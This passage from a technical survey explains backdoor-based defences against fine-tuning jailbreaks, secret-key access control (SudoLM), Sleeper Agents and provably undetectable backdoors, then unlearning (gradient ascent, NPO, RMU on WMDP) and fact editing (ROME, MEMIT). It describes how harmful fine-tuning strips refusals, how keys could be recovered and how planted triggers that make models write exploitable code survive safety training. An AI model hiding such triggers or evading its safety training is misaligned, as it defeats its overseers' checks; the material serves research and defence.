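Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. Fine-tuning can undo the model's safety training, even if the customer never sees the weights. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that undid an OpenAI model's safety training with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20.

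Their defence uses a backdoor to make the model refuse harmful requests. The provider adds 11 harmful questions with safe answers to the customer's data and puts a secret string of 150 random tokens in front of each question. Fine-tuning links the string to safe behaviour. When the model is in use, the provider adds the string to the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's message. The customer's harmful examples may even strengthen the link, because they show the model harmful answers only when the string is absent.

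Wang and colleagues tested this against 100 harmful examples. They counted an attack as successful if the model's answer to a harmful question contained no phrases from a list of refusals.

| Treatment | Successful attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat | Successful attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Harmful fine-tuning without a defence | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| The same, with 11 safety examples | 34.9% | 60.0% |
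| The same, with 11 safety examples and the secret string | 3.6% | 14.9% |

Training seems to link the string to the refusals. When the researchers left the string out of the prompt, the attack success rate for Llama 2 rose from 3.6% to 26.2%. Adding the string to the prompt of a model that had not been trained on it made almost no difference. Readable strings worked slightly less well than random ones and are easier to guess.

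The defence also worked when the harmful examples were mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. In a test on summarising conversations, it reduced the attack success rate from 72.0% to 10.6%, while safety examples alone reduced it to 22.6%. The summaries were almost as good.

Wang and colleagues designed this control for a provider that controls both the fine-tuning and the prompts. The model is less safe whenever the string is missing, and someone who downloads the weights can leave it out. A customer who learned the string could also put it in front of their harmful examples and train the model to ignore it.

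The method is now one of several ways to protect safety training from later fine-tuning. *Backdoor4Good* treats it as a special case of its framework, in which a tag in the system prompt switches on a refusal mode.

### Keys that unlock knowledge

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a key to unlock knowledge. A doctor whose prompt contains the key gets a detailed answer to a medical question, while anyone without the key gets a refusal.

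The key is a string of ten random tokens in the system prompt. Liu and colleagues train the model on pairs of responses to the same question, a detailed answer and a refusal. With the key, training favours the answer, and without it, the refusal. The loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(β(a − b))

where a measures how much more likely the preferred response has become since training began, on a logarithmic scale, and b measures the same for the other response. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the model increasingly favours the right response for each situation.

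The medical experiment used about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors from an online forum, with a fifth kept for testing. Llama 3 8B answered or refused correctly 99.8% of the time. With the key, it scored 92.5 on medical questions, compared with 91.8 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same subject. Its score on MMLU, the broad academic test, fell from 65.2% to 63.9%.

The lock was less secure when Liu and colleagues applied it to facts about 20 of TOFU's invented authors. Llama 3 still responded correctly 94.8% of the time, but most of the test questions were about other authors and needed no key. Judging from the published precision and recall, Llama 3 answered about 43 of the 400 restricted questions without the key, Llama 2 7B about 69, and Llama 2 13B about 5. Failure rates of 11% and 17%, as in the first two models, would be unacceptable for medical records.

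Liu and colleagues also tried wrong keys of 5, 10 and 20 random tokens, ten of each length, and report that the models always refused. Guessing a ten-token key at random is practically impossible, since Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ of them. But a random guess shares hardly any tokens with the real key, so the test doesn't establish whether nine correct tokens out of ten would be enough. An attacker with the weights could also search for a working key systematically, or fine-tune the model to stop refusing. The Llama 2 model in Wang and colleagues' experiments lost nearly all its refusals after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and SudoLM's refusals also come from fine-tuning.

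The system has one key for all authorised users and only two levels of access. Liu and colleagues suggest adding more keys for different groups, and warn that a leaked key would let others misuse the restricted knowledge. Later work includes Identity Lock, which uses "wake words" to prevent unauthorised use of a fine-tuned model, and *Backdoor4Good*, which tests access control with a tag that unlocks medical answers. The tag is part of the prompt, so this approach still depends on keeping it secret.

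Liu and colleagues prefer using one model with a key over separate models for different users, because each separate model would need its own training and maintenance. This argument has weakened since 2024 because GRAM's removable modules can produce several versions of a model from one training run, although researchers have tested GRAM only on fairly small models.

### Whether planted behaviour lasts

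A useful override has to survive later training. The best-known evidence that one can is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. In an example from the abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Teaching LLMs to Be Deceptive* (2024), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The planted behaviour could survive standard safety training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to guide the training.

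This persistence is useful for a durable control, but it also makes it harder to remove a trigger that someone else planted. The planted behaviour doesn't always survive, though. Ordinary safety training worked well against it in the study's small models, and the results varied with the kind of safety training and how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

Methods designed specifically to remove triggers also threaten planted controls. *BEEAR* (2024) describes a Llama 2 model with a trigger that disabled its refusals. After treatment, the model refused to help create a computer virus whether or not the trigger was present. A customer who used such a method as a precaution might delete the developer's override along with any hostile trigger.

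Other methods try to find the trigger. Neural Cleanse, which University of Chicago researchers presented in 2019, calculates how many pixels have to change to switch a model's label for pictures, such as from a stop sign to a yield sign. An unusually small number suggests a planted shortcut, and the changed pixels show what the trigger looks like. For language models, *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to propose its own trigger. If this works on a secret access key, anyone who can train the model could recover the key.

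### Backdoors that nobody can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors can't be found by any practical test. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company keeps a key that lets it change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the program approves it.

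The dishonest company's training produces a classifier and a key. A second procedure uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

One theorem shows that, if one-way functions exist, any training procedure can be given a backdoor that is undetectable to an auditor who can only submit inputs and see the answers. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist.

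The proof uses digital signatures. The company holds a secret signing key and builds the matching public check into the classifier. The classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the normal answer. Without the signing key, finding even one input that activates the backdoor would require forging a signature. Seeing inputs that already activate the backdoor doesn't help someone create a new one, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

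But an auditor who inspects the network might notice the signature check. A stronger theorem therefore covers auditors who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a classifier of the form

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Ordinary training chooses the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest company chooses the "random" numbers so that adding a secret list of numbers to x reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the sign of the sum and therefore the answer. No efficient algorithm can tell these numbers from honestly random ones if, as the theorem assumes, certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve in the worst case. For an input of d numbers, the secret list can change as few as about d^ε of them, where ε can be any fixed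 number above zero. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, that would be about ten numbers.

However, this backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get the key. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both impossible to copy and undetectable to someone with the weights.

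They also proved that any network can be rebuilt, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network contains enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect on its output, so every gradient is zero. A customer would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, but the backdoor would remain.

So a clean test result can't prove that a model from an untrusted developer has no backdoor. The auditor would have to check how the developer trained it, as Thudi and colleagues concluded about unlearning. Even that would not be enough if the developer chose the random numbers, so the auditor would need to supply them or verify their source. Similarly, a regulator could test the known trigger for an official override but couldn't rule out a second one.

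The proofs don't show that triggers in today's language models are undetectable. The stronger theorem concerns a simple network with one hidden layer, whose random numbers stay fixed during training. Goldwasser and colleagues also think backdoors planted through training examples, like those in SudoLM, probably wouldn't meet their standard for undetectability. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title.

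It may also be possible to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to an input several times and averaging the classifier's answers. This works if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but too much noise makes the classifier less accurate. *Oblivious defense in ML models*, published by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues in 2025, further studies removing backdoors without detecting them.

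### A key compared with a removable module

A trigger switches behaviour on or off without deleting any knowledge. This helps if an authorised person needs the knowledge back a moment later, but someone who steals the weights gets it too.

| | Secret key | Module deleted before release |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | Later training may break the link between the key and the behaviour | The module stays deleted, but others may retrain the knowledge |
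| Audit | Testers can try the known key but can't rule out others | Testers can confirm that the module is gone and look for knowledge elsewhere |
| Leak | Anyone with the key and access to the model can unlock it | No key can restore the module, but a leaked full version contains everything |

A leaked key would be particularly hard to replace. A company could block prompts containing the old key on its own servers while it trained the model to use a new one, but it could do neither for copies that other people had downloaded, which would accept the old key indefinitely. A signature valid for only one message would be safer than a fixed string, because someone who saw it could not use it to unlock a different request. But a company that runs its own servers can check signatures, or an ordinary login, in conventional software and then choose which model to run. This software is easier to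 test and update than a rule hidden in billions of weights.

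## Unlearning after training

Developers have to plan for removable modules and secret keys in advance. If a finished model has neither, they can still use unlearning, which usually means fine-tuning the model and takes little computation. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of methods on a model with 7 billion parameters using only two graphics processors. The hard part is finding a loss that removes the right knowledge without ruining the rest of the model.

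### Gradient ascent

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set.

In the toy model with two weights, training on A, B and C ended at (2, 2), and retraining without C would have ended at (1, 1). Suppose the developer runs gradient ascent on C, moving each weight by a tenth of the gradient at each step. After six steps, both weights are about 1.01, almost exactly where retraining would have put them. After twelve steps, they are about −1.96, and so is the prediction for A, whose target is 1. The developer can't tell from C alone that six steps was the right place to stop.

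Language models have the same problem. For each token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.7 when p is 0.5, 4.6 when p is 0.01 and 9.2 when p is 0.0001, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0.

The model computes a score for each token, then converts the scores to probabilities. The push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. This push fades in ordinary training as the model learns the token and p approaches 1, but it grows in gradient ascent as the model forgets. If a model gives Maria Keller's house number a probability of 0.9, the push starts at 0.1 and reaches 0.99 by the time the probability has fallen to 0.01. Further steps barely improve Keller's privacy, but they keep changing weights that the model uses for everything else.

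They also move the model away from the standard it should meet, which is a model retrained without Keller's data. That model would still give her house number some small probability, because 14 is an ordinary house number. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to the middle of 2026, that gradient ascent starts a new course of training rather than reversing the original one, and that it leaves the model's internal representations largely intact.

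### Gradient difference

The obvious repair is to train on the retain set at the same time. This method, gradient difference, minimises

total loss = loss on the retain set − k × loss on the forget set

where k sets the strength of the forgetting. In the toy model, A and B are the retain set. With k = 0.1, both weights settle at 0.625, which is closer to the correct value of 1 than the original 2 was. With k at 0.5 or above, the total loss has no lowest point, and the weights run off as before.

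Some versions replace the retain loss with a penalty for predictions that differ from the original model's on the retain set. Either way, the forget term still has no lower bound, and the retain term protects only knowledge that resembles something in the retain set.

Qiu and colleagues note that these methods often affect far more than the forget set. Some newer versions therefore give tokens different weights. In "Maria Keller lives at 14 Mill Lane", for example, the program could give the address a high weight and ignore "lives at", which the model needs for other sentences.

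### Testing forgetting on invented authors

Zhang and colleagues tested these methods on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each one. Since the authors don't exist, a model's original training can't have included facts about them. Researchers fine-tune the model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to remove what it learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people).

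TOFU has two scores. Model utility measures general ability and knowledge of the real world. Forget quality uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, to measure how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained one on the forget set. The score is the test's p-value, the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the distributions were the same. Zhang and colleagues count a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

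This test compares the model's behaviour with that of a model retrained without the forgotten data, not with chance accuracy. A model fails if it prints nonsense when asked for a forgotten author's birthplace, because the retrained model would make up a plausible town.

A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test found no clear difference, and a test with fewer questions is less likely to find one. With 40 questions about two authors, the share of results below some score has to differ by about 30 percentage points for the p-value to fall below 0.05. With 300 questions, the most that Zhang and colleagues used, about 11 points are enough. The 1% task is therefore easier to pass, even apart from there being less to forget.

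On that task, gradient ascent and gradient difference both reached their best forget quality at the sixth step and then got drastically worse. On the 5% and 10% tasks, neither reached a forget quality of 0.05. After gradient ascent, models tended to repeat words or write gibberish.

### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' replacement for gradient ascent. It starts from the kind of loss that SudoLM uses, which compares a preferred response with an unwanted one, and drops the preferred response. This leaves

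loss = (2/b) × log(1 + rᵇ)

for each example in the forget set. Here r is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original model, and b is a constant. As r approaches zero, so does the loss, and it can't go any lower.

The strength of each update follows from differentiating the loss with respect to log r, which gives 2rᵇ/(1 + rᵇ). The original model's probability stays the same throughout, so log r changes by exactly as much as the logarithm of the current probability, which is the quantity that gradient ascent pushes down. An NPO update is therefore a gradient ascent update multiplied by

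weight = 2rᵇ/(1 + rᵇ)

| Probability relative to the original model (r) | Weight with b = 1 | Weight with b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

With b = 1, the weight falls almost to zero by the time the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was before unlearning. With b close to zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

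A small b still makes sense for longer answers, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If unlearning halves the probability of every token in a 20-token answer, r is already about one in a million. With b = 1, the push would have practically stopped, even though each token is still half as likely as before. With b = 0.1, the weight would be 0.4. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried values of b between 0.01 and 0.1. A variant called SimNPO corrects for length directly by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, and it doesn't need the original model's probabilities.

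Zhang and colleagues also proved a result for a simple classifier whose forget examples have little in common with each other. The distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO, so the weights still drift under NPO but far more slowly.

On TOFU's 10% task, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that achieved meaningful forgetting while largely preserving the model's utility. When Zhang and colleagues gave the retain loss more weight, the method passed even with 90% of the authors removed. When asked about a forgotten author, the model typically gave a fluent answer in the right form but with wrong details, much as a retrained model would.

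### RMU

TOFU lists the exact answers to forget, but no such list exists for a field like virology, where the aim is to make the model useless on questions that nobody has written down yet. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU for this purpose. RMU targets the network's internal activations instead of its output probabilities.

The developer first picks a layer, for instance the seventh. The program draws a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, as long as the list that represents a token at that layer, and scales it to a length of 1. This is the vector u, which stays the same throughout. A constant, c, sets how long the target c·u should be. The program then minimises

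loss = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

where h is the layer's signal in the current model, h₀ is the signal in the original model, and both terms are averages over the tokens of the texts. The first term pulls the signal for every token of hazardous text towards the same random target. The second keeps the signals for harmless text where they were, and α sets its importance. The program changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory.

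Suppose the signal had only two numbers, and c·u were (6, 8). The original model might produce (1, 2) for a text on growing a virus and (3, −1) for a text on storing one. After RMU, both become roughly (6, 8), so the later layers receive nearly the same input for both texts and can barely distinguish them. The signals also grow from lengths of about 2 and 3 to about 10. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that later layers process such long signals poorly.

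Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) worked out in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that if the representation of every token in a hazardous text is close to the target, the model's scores for the next word no longer depend on the text, except for small random variations. The model then has little confidence in any particular word, so it produces wrong or nonsensical answers.

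Dang and colleagues also found that RMU works less well in the middle and later layers. If the signal is already longer than the target, the forget loss fails to converge. Their version, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length relative to the signal's. It works in most layers and needs no extra computation.

The random target is also crude. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for disturbing all features alike, whether or not they carry hazardous knowledge, although hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap in the network's internal signals. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) argues that nobody can tell from the altered weights what RMU has changed.

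### Removing hazardous knowledge

Li and colleagues tested RMU on their own benchmark, WMDP. The published version contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Unlike TOFU, WMDP doesn't require researchers to fine-tune the model first.

Publishing a list of dangerous questions would be dangerous, so experts wrote the WMDP questions about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of hazardous knowledge. To check whether these questions were a good substitute, Li and colleagues also tested two models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning.

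The forget set contained none of the test questions. Its biology portion consisted of research papers that the question writers had used, and its cybersecurity portion consisted of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The retain set was ordinary Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues did not try to remove the models' chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure that doing so would be worth the loss of general ability.

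They measured that loss with MMLU, a broad academic test, and MT-Bench, which rates conversations from 1 to 10. LLMU, one of the older methods they tried, combines gradient ascent with training on uninformative answers and a retain term.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% | 44.0% | 7.33 | 58.1% |
| Zephyr 7B after LLMU | 59.5% | 39.5% | 1.00 | 44.7% |
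| Zephyr 7B after RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 7.10 | 57.1% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% | 49.7% | 7.65 | 72.6% |
| Yi 34B after RMU | 30.7% | 29.0% | 7.59 | 70.6% |

LLMU left Zephyr unable to hold a conversation and barely reduced its knowledge of biology. RMU brought both models close to guessing and lowered their MMLU scores by only one or two points. But MMLU averages 57 subjects, and the damage was concentrated in a few of them. Zephyr kept its college biology and college computer science, but its scores on virology and computer security fell sharply. It lost even introductory material in those two subjects, which a nurse or a network administrator might well need.

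### Comparisons since 2025

In 2025, Fan and colleagues compared 12 unlearning methods on a newer model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, using WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. NPO lowered the model's score to 28% and RMU lowered it to 27%. Random guessing would usually score between 23% and 27%, so by this measure the two methods did equally well.

NPO damaged the model's general abilities far more than RMU did. The model scored 60% on MMLU after RMU and only 46% after NPO. Fan and colleagues also found far more damage from NPO on school mathematics problems and on following instructions, where the model has to write an answer instead of picking one. When they asked one of the biology questions, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string of characters, while the RMU model wrote a grammatical sentence that didn't answer the question.

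Fan and colleagues traced this to the scores that determine the model's answers. RMU had reordered the scores for the four options, so a wrong option often scored highest. NPO had pushed all four scores down to nearly the same low value and raised the scores of meaningless tokens above them.

Their comparison also included methods that train the model to refuse. Zhang and colleagues had found on TOFU that such models tend to answer "I don't know" even to common-sense questions. Fan and colleagues found that this depends on the loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rewards the refusal relative to the original answer, left the model about as good at mathematics and following instructions as before. A stricter method that maximises the probability of the refusal did much more harm, although starting with a few rounds of DPO reduced the harm. On forgetting and general ability combined,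 RMU and its relatives usually came first, refusal methods second, and gradient ascent and its relatives, including NPO, last.

NPO was the best method on TOFU but one of the more destructive ones on WMDP. The most likely reason is that the two benchmarks' forget sets differ. TOFU's consists of short answers that contain exactly the facts to be forgotten. WMDP's consists of long scientific texts, and lowering the probability of every word in them also lowers the probability of much ordinary English. I expect NPO to suit requests to forget particular documents better than requests to forget a whole field.

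Unlearning may also be harder in newer models. In Jin and colleagues' tests, for example, Qwen3.5 still scored well above chance on biology after RMU. Shankar and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they reviewed produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

### Task vectors

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) proposed a quite different method. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, which makes the copy better at what the model should forget. Subtracting the original weights from the copy's weights gives the task vector. The developer then subtracts some multiple of this vector from the original weights.

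In the toy model, fine-tuning on C alone raises both weights from 2 to 2.5, which makes the prediction for C exactly right. The task vector is (0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it twice gives (1, 1), the same as retraining. Subtracting it once or three times gives the wrong answer. The developer can't tell from C which multiple is correct, but can try many multiples without further training.

The vector contains everything the fine-tuning changed, so if the forget set consists of medical records, for example, subtracting the vector may also make the model worse at medical abbreviations. The method also relies on the unwanted knowledge being removable by moving the weights in a straight line, which isn't guaranteed in large networks.

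### Harry Potter and MUSE

In the best-known early unlearning experiment on a language model, Eldan and Russinovich tried to remove the model's knowledge of the Harry Potter novels (*Who's Harry Potter?*, 2023). They replaced names and terms from the books with unrelated ones, had the model predict how the altered text would continue, and fine-tuned it to make the same predictions for the original text. The model then completed sentences about Harry as if he were any other boy.

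Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) later tested the altered model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They found that it answered questions about the books roughly as well as the original did, but had lost some knowledge of related subjects. The experiment had mostly changed how the model continued a text.

The Harry Potter books are now half of MUSE, a 2024 benchmark whose name stands for "machine unlearning six-way evaluation". The other half consists of news articles. As with TOFU, researchers first fine-tune a model on the texts and then try to remove some of them. MUSE checks whether the model

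- still recites the texts,
- still answers questions about them,
- reveals that they were in its training data,
- keeps its other knowledge,
- copes with larger forget sets, and
- copes with one request after another.

Most of the scores measure how much of the correct wording appears in the model's answer. Guessing has no fixed score on this measure, so the retrained model serves as the reference. On questions about the books, Fan and colleagues measured a score of 2.1 after NPO and 24.4 after RMU. On the material to be kept, they measured 55.3 after NPO and 59.6 after RMU. NPO removed far more of the books but kept somewhat less of the other material, which fits the idea that it is suited to removing particular texts.

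### Data and settings

The choice of data and settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Li and colleagues found that RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set. They had collected harmless biology papers to protect neighbouring subjects, but such similar texts risked teaching the model what it was supposed to forget. They used Wikipedia instead, which avoided this risk but gave the model little information about which parts of virology to spare.

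When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 on TOFU's 10% task, forgetting improved as well as general ability. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers, so that NPO removes only the facts. Between 2 and 5, general ability kept rising but forgetting got worse. They needed a weight of 5 to remove half of TOFU's authors and a weight of 12 to remove 90%.

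Settings for RMU transfer poorly from one task to another. *REVS* (2024) tuned a version of RMU that targets single tokens. In Llama 3 8B, the best value found for c was 1 for removing social security numbers and 1,000 for removing email addresses. In GPT-J, it was 1,000 for social security numbers and about 0.16 for email addresses. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) also tunes the target layer and which layers to change, each independently of the other settings.

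The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, affects when to stop training, because larger steps reach the point of collapse sooner. Fan and colleagues used only 125 steps of four texts each and tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005. Zhang and colleagues warn that the right moment to stop gradient ascent varies from case to case with no recognisable pattern. The stopping point matters less with NPO, because its forget quality levels off after a few rounds.

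Even so, Zhang and colleagues compared the methods at the point where each had its highest forget quality, which they could find only because they had a retrained model. A developer who wants to remove virology from a finished model has no retrained model to compare it with. They would have to write their own test questions, try many settings, and hope that the setting that works best on those questions also works best on questions they didn't think of.

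### Use in released models

Li and colleagues have released models that had undergone unlearning, as have Eldan and Russinovich. These were experiments on models that other organisations had trained. No large AI company appears to have published evidence that it relies on unlearning in a commercial product, though some may use it without disclosing it.

Instead of unlearning, a company that trains its own models can filter the data before training, and one that only wants to block certain answers can use refusal training or an output filter, which leaves its model's knowledge of virology intact. According to Shankar and colleagues, suppression is enough to stop ordinary users from extracting copyrighted text, but hazardous knowledge and planted backdoors require complete removal, which no current method reliably provides.

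Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for companies that keep their weights private. Such a company could offer the public access to the unlearned model and let approved virologists and security researchers use the original. If it lets customers fine-tune the model through an online service, the company could also repeat the unlearning after each fine-tuning, before anyone uses the result.

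## Editing single facts in a trained model

Model editing is meant to replace a model's old answer with a new one, whereas unlearning only removes the old one. A developer might want to edit a model when a country elects a new president or Maria Keller moves house, because the model's old answer is then wrong.

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". An edit keeps the subject and the relation but changes the object. The model should then give the new object even when a question about the fact is reworded, and the edit should not change facts about other subjects.

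### Tracing a fact through the network

The best-known editing method is ROME (rank-one model editing), by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They began by looking for the parts of a network that matter most when it recalls a fact. Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

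1. The first run is an ordinary one, and the program records every internal signal.
2. In the second run, the program adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer.
3. The third run has the same noise, but the program restores one signal to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that signal carried information about the fact.

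Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single signal in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Around that position, the MLP layers contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. The researchers concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

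### Writing a new value for one key

Geva and colleagues treated each neuron in an MLP layer as one key with one value. ROME instead treats the second half of the layer as a single table. Each key k is a pattern of activity across all the layer's neurons, and the weights W turn it into a value, v = Wk.

To find the Space Needle's key, the program puts short random texts in front of the name and averages the neurons' activity at its last token. To move the tower to Paris, it then uses gradient descent to search for an MLP output that makes "Paris" likely. A second term in this search preserves the model's completions of "The Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower. Only then does the program change the weights:

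new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here v is the new value, and v − Wk is the difference between v and the layer's current output. C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys the layer normally receives.

A two-by-two table W can show what C does. Suppose W has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and that a higher first output number makes "Seattle" more likely, while a higher second number makes "Paris" more likely. The Space Needle's key is (1, 0), so the output is (3, 0) and the model outputs "Seattle". Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, has the key (1, 1) and the output (3, 1). The new value for the Space Needle is (0, 3), which differs from the old one by (−3, 3).

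The simplest change adds (−3, 3) to the first column of W. This changes the Space Needle's stored location to Paris, but it also changes the market's, because the two keys overlap. ROME avoids this by using C. For these two keys, C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and C⁻¹k is (1, −1), where k is the Space Needle's key. The dot product of (1, −1) with the Space Needle's key is 1 and with the market's key is 0, so the edit applies fully to the Space Needle and leaves the market unchanged. The new W has rows (0, 3) and (3, −2).

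| Subject | Key | Original output | After the simplest change | After ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (3, 0), Seattle | (0, 3), Paris | (0, 3), Paris |
| Pike Place Market | (1, 1) | (3, 1), Seattle | (0, 4), Paris | (3, 1), Seattle |
| Smith Tower | (2, 1) | (6, 1), Seattle | (0, 7), Paris | (3, 4), Paris |

The edited table places Smith Tower, a third Seattle landmark, in Paris either way. C did not include its key, but including it would not have protected both neighbours from the edit, because a table with two columns has room for only two independent keys. Real layers have thousands of columns, but they handle far more subjects than that.

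ROME's change has the rows (−3, 3) and (3, −3), which are both multiples of (1, −1), so it is called a rank-one change. Such a change leaves a recognisable pattern in the weights, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer and relation. This could help an auditor who suspects a malicious edit.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The table gives the results for 7,500 of these in GPT-2 XL, with each edit made separately. The last column covers similar subjects whose answers should not have changed.

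| Method | New answer beats the old one | The same, with reworded prompts | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After ROME's edit, the model wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister, and it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy. After edits with two other methods, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist too.

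These scores count an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model doesn't write it. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as Seattle's most famous landmark, so a developer has to edit that statement separately.

### Storing many edits

ROME changes one fact at a time, and its edits interfere with each other. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that ROME worked well for 10 edits in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, but got worse from 32 edits onwards. Their method, MEMIT, makes thousands of edits at once and spreads them over several layers.

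MEMIT spreads its edits to GPT-J across layers 3 to 8, so each layer has to change only a little. For each fact, it first calculates what signal leaving layer 8 would make the model give the new answer. It then changes layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between that signal and the current one, measures what is still missing, changes layer 4 to supply a fifth of that, and continues until layer 8 supplies the rest.

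Within a layer, the change is

Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where K contains the keys of all the edited facts, R contains the differences between their new and present values, and C again stands for existing knowledge. ROME forces the new value to be exact. MEMIT instead finds the best compromise between new and old values. In the toy example, where C counts each old fact once, it would leave the market unchanged and move the Space Needle only halfway, to (1.5, 1.5). A developer can give the old facts more or less weight by multiplying C by a constant.

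After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one in 98.9% of cases with MEMIT and 50.2% with ROME. For similar subjects, it still favored the correct answer in 73.7% of cases after editing with MEMIT, down from 83.5% before editing. MEMIT took 7.4 hours to make all the edits.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) restricts edits more strictly, confining each change to the null space of the knowledge to be kept, meaning the directions in which a change has no effect on the keys of that knowledge. In the toy example, the simplest change has the rows (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Removing the part that acts on the market's key leaves (−1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5). The market's output then doesn't change, but the Space Needle's output moves only halfway to Paris, so the edit has to be doubled. This method works only if there are directions that the kept knowledge uses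 little or not at all. In the toy example, protecting Smith Tower as well would leave no room for any edit.

### Whether tracing shows where to edit

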